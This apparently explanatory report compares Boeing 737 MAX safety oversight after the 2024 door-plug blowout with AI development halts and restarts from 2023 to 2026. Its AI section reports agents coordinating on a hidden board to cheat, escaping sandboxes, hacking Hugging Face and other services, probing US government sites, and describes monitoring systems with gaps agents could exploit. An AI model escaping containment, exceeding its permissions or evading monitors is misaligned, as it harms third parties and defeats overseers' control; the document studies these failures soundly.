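Other faults in the design took longer to resolve. Boeing found that the engine's anti-ice system could overheat the inlet and weaken the structure around it. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 were already in service with this system, and the FAA had airlines tell pilots to use it only in actual or expected icing conditions, according to Aviation A2Z (2026). In late 2023 Boeing asked for an exemption to deliver the MAX 7 with the same fault, but withdrew the request a few weeks after the January 2024 blowout. The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 with a redesigned system, and Boeing plans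 to refit the older aircraft.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 was climbing through 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon, when a door-sized panel flew out of its side. The panel was a plug that Boeing fits for airlines that don't use the opening as an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The aircraft was about two months old.

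The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that workers in the factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets beside it, which meant removing the four bolts that stopped it from sliding upwards. Boeing's rules required anyone who undid finished work to create a removal record, which would have led to an inspection afterwards, but nobody created one. A crew later closed the plug without the bolts, and it moved upwards by fractions of an inch over the following flights until it came free. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* reports that none of the specialists trained to open and close these plugs was at work when the crew closed it.

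The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found at least ten years of documented problems with compliance with the removal rule. Workers found the instructions hard to use and got too little training in them, and Boeing had not adjusted properly as its workforce became less experienced. The FAA had accepted Boeing's attempts to correct the problem, none of which worked. CBS News reported that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said both Boeing and the FAA should have seen the deficiencies.

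The day after the blowout, the FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s with the same kind of plug. It approved a detailed inspection on 24 January, and airlines resumed flights within days. Requiring the inspection was sensible for those aircraft, since a missing or loose bolt is easy to see once someone removes the cabin panel, but it could not reveal what other work the factory had left undone.

### Three hundred audits

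The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General began examining the FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories before the blowout. It found that the FAA had done over 300 audits in three years, far more than the required minimum of 54. But assembling a 737 and a 787 takes more than 6,800 separate processes. At that rate, if each audit covered one process, the FAA would need over 60 years to check them all.

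Inspectors therefore had to choose well what to check, and the FAA gave them little help. They often picked areas they knew from earlier jobs, and rarely visited outside the weekday first shift. The FAA did not record which processes inspectors checked unless they found something wrong. It also didn't ask Boeing for data showing where workers most often had to redo work.

The classification of problems was even weaker. Boeing had to find the root cause of a violation only if an inspector called it "systemic", and could simply correct any violation called "isolated". Of 107 violations involving inspection and testing at the 737 factory, inspectors called three systemic. They classified a fault in written instructions as isolated, although workers used those instructions on every aircraft.

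The 787 provided a useful comparison. Boeing requires a supplier to measure one of the first parts from a new production line in detail to confirm that the line can make it correctly. Only one of the seven 787 fuselage sections the auditors examined had passed such a check, and it was the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first check on the 534th section it made. Seven sections are too few to prove that the checks prevented errors, and a careful supplier would probably both do the check and build better parts. The result still suggests the FAA could have found the weak suppliers by reading their paperwork.

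Auditors had criticised the FAA's supervision of suppliers in 2008. A joint review of the 787 by the FAA and Boeing, which began after the Boston battery fire and ended in 2014, had criticised it too. The FAA had no policy for following up such reviews, and many of the same weaknesses remained in 2024.

### The production cap

In January 2024 the FAA also barred Boeing from increasing MAX production beyond 38 aircraft a month. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, called the cap unprecedented. Most safeguards in earlier cases added a test or an inspection, but this one limited the speed of production. Boeing's finance chief had identified that speed as the problem when he said the company had for years prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over building them properly.

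The FAA and Boeing agreed on measurements that would show when the factory was ready to speed up. Over the same period in which it raised the production limit twice, the FAA gave back Boeing's right to certify its own aircraft.

| From | MAX aircraft allowed per month | Who certified finished MAX aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | No limit | FAA |
| January 2024 | 38 | FAA |
| September 2025 | 38 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks |
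| October 2025 | 42 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks |
| May 2026 | 47 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks |
| July 2026 | 47 | Boeing |

At the first rate increase, Boeing told Fortune (2025) that it had followed a "disciplined process", and the FAA promised that its supervision would not change. AviationPros reported that before the second increase, Boeing tested its system at the higher rate and FAA inspectors reviewed the production lines. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, wants about six months between increases and eventually a rate of 63 a month. He also said that the main factory, in Renton near Seattle, could not reach 57 a month with its current safety and quality processes, which is one reason Boeing opened another line in nearby Everett.

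The effect of the cap itself is hard to judge because Boeing has often been unable to reach it. Output fell well below 38 a month in 2024, according to AP's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* (2025), and a long strike that autumn stopped production. In September 2026, Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that a shortage of wings was delaying a steady rate of 47 a month. The cap probably mattered most as an assurance that Boeing could not rush later to make up for lost time.

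### Certificates in alternate weeks

In 2024 the auditors complained that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when to return Boeing's certification powers. The FAA later made that decision partly by experiment. From 29 September 2025, Boeing's authorised employees and FAA inspectors issued the certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that after eight months the two groups were finding similar production problems, and it returned full authority to Boeing from 20 July 2026.

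Comparing the two groups was much better than relying on Boeing's assurances, and the result could have gone against Boeing. But Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was watching. The FAA also didn't publish the numbers or say in advance how large a difference would count against Boeing.

A more serious limitation is that both groups could miss the same fault, in which case their findings would still agree. The FAA had been certifying every MAX since 2019, so its own inspectors must have cleared the Alaska Airlines aircraft in October 2023 with four bolts missing behind a cabin panel. The final inspection was never likely to catch such mistakes, so the FAA gave up less in July 2026 than it might seem.

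The FAA argued that its inspectors could do more good earlier in production. It had said it would put more of them at critical stages of assembly and have them check whether employees could report problems without fear of retaliation (FAA, 2025). If it does so, the return of authority will be a reasonable relaxation. But if it later reduces the number of inspectors, there will be less FAA oversight both during assembly and at certification, and the aircraft's certificates will not show the difference.

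Recent evidence suggested that Boeing's authorised employees needed protection. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one aircraft, for hundreds of violations around the time of the blowout. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the authorised unit to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on schedule. The member had judged correctly, but the case shows that the pressure continued after the 2020 law had banned it. Ryan (2026), in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, reported that Boeing had paid the fine.

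### Late 2026

By December 2026 the FAA had certified every version of the MAX. In September, the timing of the MAX 10's approval had still depended on a federal safety review of its flight-management software (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing faces potential 737 Max 10 delay as FAA reviews software issue*). For the MAX 7, the FAA (2026) emphasised that it had done or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, pilot behaviour and alerts, the areas where it had trusted Boeing too much with MCAS. On 4 December, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* that Southwest was days away from receiving the first MAX 7.

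The FAA also acted on a hazard before it had harmed anyone. In August it ordered inspections of 471 MAX aircraft for cracks in metal sheets that reinforce the areas around doors. *FAA orders crack inspections for hundreds of Boeing 737 Max jets* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that inspectors had found such cracks only in older 737s with a similar design. Boeing said it had already extended its own inspection instructions to the MAX. The order was slow to come, though, as the FAA had required the same checks on the older aircraft in 2021.

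Boeing's factories are still under scrutiny. Its new line in Everett was on its production certificate by late November, but the FAA had not finished the audit that Boeing needed before it could deliver aircraft from there, according to Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*. On 20 November the inspector general announced another audit of how the FAA supervises manufacturers and their suppliers. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) also reported that Boeing was preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs from its commercial business because production was growing more slowly than planned. The NTSB had linked the missing bolts partly to a loss of experienced workers, so the effect of the cuts on safety depends a lot on which workers leave.

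### A repaired aircraft and an unrepaired factory

One reason the software stayed safe is that Boeing had to get it right only once. Every MAX runs the same version, and engineers can test it thoroughly before anyone installs it. But thousands of people have to build each aircraft correctly, and a rule about removal records works only if mechanics follow it every time. The Space Shuttle's redesigned booster joint had a similar advantage over the shuttle's foam, which workers shaped by hand.

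Regulators in several countries reviewed MCAS for 20 months, and Boeing could not sell the aircraft until they were satisfied. But nobody made the restart conditional on changes at the factory, so Boeing could resume deliveries with the same production habits as before. It then had to rebuild output with many new employees after the pandemic.

The MCAS crashes had killed 346 people, whereas a missing removal record had usually led to nothing worse than a note in an audit. After ten years of such notes, the people responsible had got used to them, a process that sociologists of the Shuttle disasters call the normalization of deviance. The grounding had been about MCAS, so the factory's safeguards, which were already broken, stayed that way after the 2020 restart.

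Boeing and the FAA both accept much of this. In June 2024 Mike Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, told the Senate that the agency had been too "hands-off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The FAA now says it watches the work directly and that the eight months of comparisons justified trusting Boeing again. Boeing says it has simplified its instructions, improved training and reduced how much work mechanics do out of sequence. Stephanie Pope, who runs its commercial aircraft business, says Boeing now uses its safety management system to decide when production is stable enough to increase. Boeing's decision not to force output up to 47 in late 2026 supports her claim, although a shortage of wings left the company little choice.

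Competition explains Boeing's haste in developing the MAX better than it explains the later haste in the factory. Boeing rushed the MAX because Airbus had a better product and customers were leaving. By the 2020s both companies had sold out their production for years ahead. Airbus gained during the groundings, and by October 2025 it had delivered more A320s in total than Boeing had 737s, despite starting 20 years later. But an airline that cancelled its MAX order would have joined the end of a long queue at Airbus, so Boeing kept most of its customers. In May 2026 it had orders for more than 6,200 aircraft, and new buyers of the 737 or 787 faced a wait until the 2030s. De Havilland had no such protection during the Comet groundings. Boeing could slow down without losing most of its customers, and its pressure to hurry came mostly from the need to turn those orders into cash.

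## AI: halts and restarts, 2023–2026

Italy's privacy regulator halted ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked another chatbot, Grok, in January 2026. Later that year, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Governments decided when the chatbot halts could end, whereas the companies decided for themselves when to resume training, and outsiders could check little of the evidence behind those decisions.

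### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company cut off access from Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training on so much of it, and did not check users' ages.

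In April the authority listed its conditions for a restart. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to their data being used in training, offer ways to correct or delete false statements about them, and ask users to confirm their age. It could add a proper age check later. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. That week OpenAI gave users in all countries a setting that kept their conversations out of training, so Italy's demands may have helped people elsewhere.

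The list dealt mainly with what OpenAI would tell and offer people from then on. The authority took much longer to decide whether the company had broken the law. In December 2024 it announced a 15 million euro fine, after concluding that OpenAI had trained on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failed to report the March 2023 breach. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

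People also got around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, and that more Italians used tools that hide their location.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which is built into his social network, X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did the same a day later.

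In mid-January X restricted image edits that put real people in revealing clothes, and said it would block such images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January after the company told officials it had added safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, relying on a letter in which X listed its measures, and warned that it could block Grok again.

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the new limits by giving Grok photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised versions. They often added that the person pictured had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in late January, a fall that could be due to chance. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or similar requests.

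X may have applied stricter limits in Malaysia and Indonesia than the reporters encountered. Even so, a company's promise was a weak condition for restarting, since officials could have run a similar test in an afternoon. In March, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from digitally undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day it failed to comply.

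### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first AI developer to write down in advance when it would stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were, and set safeguards for each level. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were. Anthropic set this restart condition before it had a half-finished model to lose, whereas investigators of the Comet and the Space Shuttle had to work one out after people had died and while an idle fleet was costing money.

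The company never invoked the promise. In May 2025 it put stronger safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. On 24 February 2026 it removed the promise in version 3.0 of the policy.

Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer study the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to implement without government help. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a safety roadmap. It would delay development if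 it both led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, replied in the same article that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. A leading developer will also almost always have a rival, so it could almost always make the argument about rivals. But Anthropic's fear was realistic, since de Havilland lost years to Boeing while its Comets stood idle.

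The change counts as erosion, even though Anthropic made it openly and gave its reasons, because the chief reason was competition and the company had no new evidence that the risk was lower than it had thought in 2023. A revision in April added that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That left the decision to its executives, who used this freedom within months.

### The break-in of July 2026

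In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over May and June the agents used a hidden message board to exchange ideas for cheating, and eventually reached the internet. Staff took weeks to notice. They closed the first escape but missed a second one two days later, and shut the agents down only in July, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services.

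On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It then let each kind of work resume as it met new rules. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success, so it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

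OpenAI had a second reason to stop besides the accident. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. The company's Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules first published in 2023, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the accident, but outsiders cannot easily judge how much the framework would have achieved without it.

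### Watching the agents

Before July, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered most dangerous. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a small chunk of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive AI systems, which examine the agent's actions and its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

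On that timetable an agent could keep going for an hour after first triggering the detectors. The system also relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, which, as Forlini pointed out, does not always reflect a model's actual aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring inference (running a model, as distinct from adjusting it) adds roughly 20 percent to the computing that inference requires. If a training run needed 1,000 chips to produce the model's attempts at its tasks and 500 more to adjust the model, monitoring would take about 200 extra chips, adding 13 percent to the total. OpenAI will pay for monitoring on every run, whereas De Havilland paid once to redesign the Comet's windows, and a rival that skips monitoring can train more cheaply.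 If months pass without an alarm, managers will have a strong reason to ask whether they need so much of it.

### The first restart

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The company also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model.

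The company published some evidence from tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computers when a hacking task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but if there were 100 tests, for example, its true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. A model might also behave well because it recognises the trap, in which case the result would be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

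OpenAI said the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the July break-in. If so, the main fault was that the company had not applied them to internal tests, which left its researchers using models with weaker safeguards than its customers had.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It had good reason to, since most of the document dated from 2023 and models were approaching the thresholds it described. But a company that revises its rules while a valuable model is waiting for release has an incentive to write rules the model can pass.

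### The September failure

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training exercise reached an outside service from a network that should have contained it. 吴 (2026) reports in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* that the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes. Reviewers started work three minutes later and ended the run after two and a half hours.

The new monitoring clearly helped, since staff had taken weeks to notice the agents in the spring. But the reviewers seem to have been slower than the August rules intended, unless they suspended the agent some time before ending the run. The isolation that was supposed to make an alarm unnecessary also failed.

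On 25 September OpenAI halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Hours earlier it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quoted the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition specified no test and no role for anyone outside the company. OpenAI also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

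OpenAI kept selling its products during the halt. Four days in, it released a new model that it rated as critical for hacking ability, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026). A halt to training protects people only from models still being trained, not from those already in use.

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident and six after OpenAI had announced the wider halt. The models no longer had internet access. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, when Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) described how the company had tested its defences. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on.

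This was better evidence than the company had offered in August, because the test could go badly and partly did. But it couldn't show how many flaws the agents had missed, and a more capable model might find those. Cutting off the internet is a stronger safeguard in one respect, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an alarm. However, customers want agents that can use the web, so OpenAI will sooner or later have a commercial reason to restore access for training.

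### What outsiders could verify

OpenAI decided on both restarts itself and had no regulator to satisfy. Boeing's oversight is delegated to employees who sign certificates, but they at least act for a regulator that can ground the aircraft. Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to the technology site tbreak. She asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight.

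METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, came closest to providing an independent check. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they reported in October. METR and Redwood could report what they found but could not hold up a training run, whereas the Salk vaccine makers had to let government scientists into their plants before they could resume sales.

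By late October OpenAI had informed over 100 organisations about earlier unauthorised activity linked to its agents, compared with the five services known in August. Because the company took months to discover the extent of that activity, a quiet period after the October restart would prove little on its own.

### What the rivals did

Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Two incidents had come to light in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. The model kept operating as if it were in a simulation after it met evidence that it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts and ends the task, cut most outgoing internet traffic from its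 computing clusters, and asked METR to review the incidents. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed.

These pauses are evidence against the argument Anthropic made in February, at least for short halts. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and each stopped anyway. Without any agreement, they happened to lose time in the same summer, and this limited what either could gain. Nolan thought they were competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to fall so far behind that they lost customers. Nobody has yet tested whether a developer would stop for a year while its main rival kept training.

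The US government did not join in. The day after OpenAI's second halt, Condon reported that President Trump had agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. The company would not begin pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, on its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) cited no test that the company had to pass by then, only a need to address safety and security concerns. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced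 models, which would affect customers more directly than a delay in training.

### Would a long pause end in a leap?

Some people who worry about AI oppose long pauses because they fear the restart. While developers wait, chips improve and researchers find new methods. Suppose better chips alone would double a model's abilities every year. After a two-year pause, a developer could jump straight to a model four times as capable, and safety researchers would have had no intermediate model to learn from. People in the field call this stored-up progress an overhang.

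In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, looked for technologies whose performance had stalled and then leapt to where the old trend would have taken it. He found no clear example, so people who expect such a leap in AI have to explain why AI would differ from other technologies.

Heninger's results may reflect a lack of close matches to an AI pause, since few technologies have ever stopped for safety reasons and then restarted with much better components. A technology's progress usually stalls because of a war, a slump or a lack of buyers, and the same causes often hold back the parts it needs. Chip makers, however, sell to many industries and would probably keep improving their products while AI developers paused. The burst of nuclear tests after the halt of 1958 to 1961 is weak evidence of whether the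 weapons became better than they would have been without the halt.

The halts of 2026 can't settle the question either, because they lasted weeks and OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the first one. Small runs may partly address the worry about overhang, because researchers can use them to study how models behave before anyone commits to a large run.

### The proposals for pacing

In late July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most capable AI if necessary. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Such a mechanism would have to exist before anyone could agree on conditions for speeding up again.

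In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow the rate at which they improved their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, set out principles for a law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside tests and audits, and give evaluators the kind of access that company employees have. The government could block training it considered too dangerous.

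The evaluators would provide the independent check on repairs that was missing from OpenAI's October restart. METR and Redwood could have done this if they had been working inside the company at the time. Nuclear utilities have long sent engineers to inspect one another's plants, but AI developers guard their methods much more closely, so they would probably accept independent evaluators more readily than rivals.

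Amodei also wants to limit how fast developers can use AI to build better AI. After training a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help create the next one. Evaluators could look for problems in the meantime, but the wait would end on schedule whatever they found, so any longer halt would depend on the government's power to block training. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

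Lotz reported that on the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such limits would be harder to enforce than a waiting period, because people would first have to agree on how to measure intelligence greater than their own.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls. The 2026 halts support his point about predictability, since each company chose when to stop and what would count as ready.

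Others distrust the source of the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and asked whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown can help the leader by giving rivals less chance to catch up. The November essay partly answers this objection, because a law would take some decisions away from Amodei, but a company that helps write the rules can still shape them in its favour. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will make AI turn out well.

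Congress may consider the proposals after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, wrote that the White House might respond coolly. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states be stricter in most areas.

The deepest disagreement is about how much time it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build it first and people would lose its benefits. He believes developers can make it safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster at the AI Futures Project, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American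 lead over China is much shorter than that, so he doubts a domestic law could be enough. He would pause research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have research resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing its lead.
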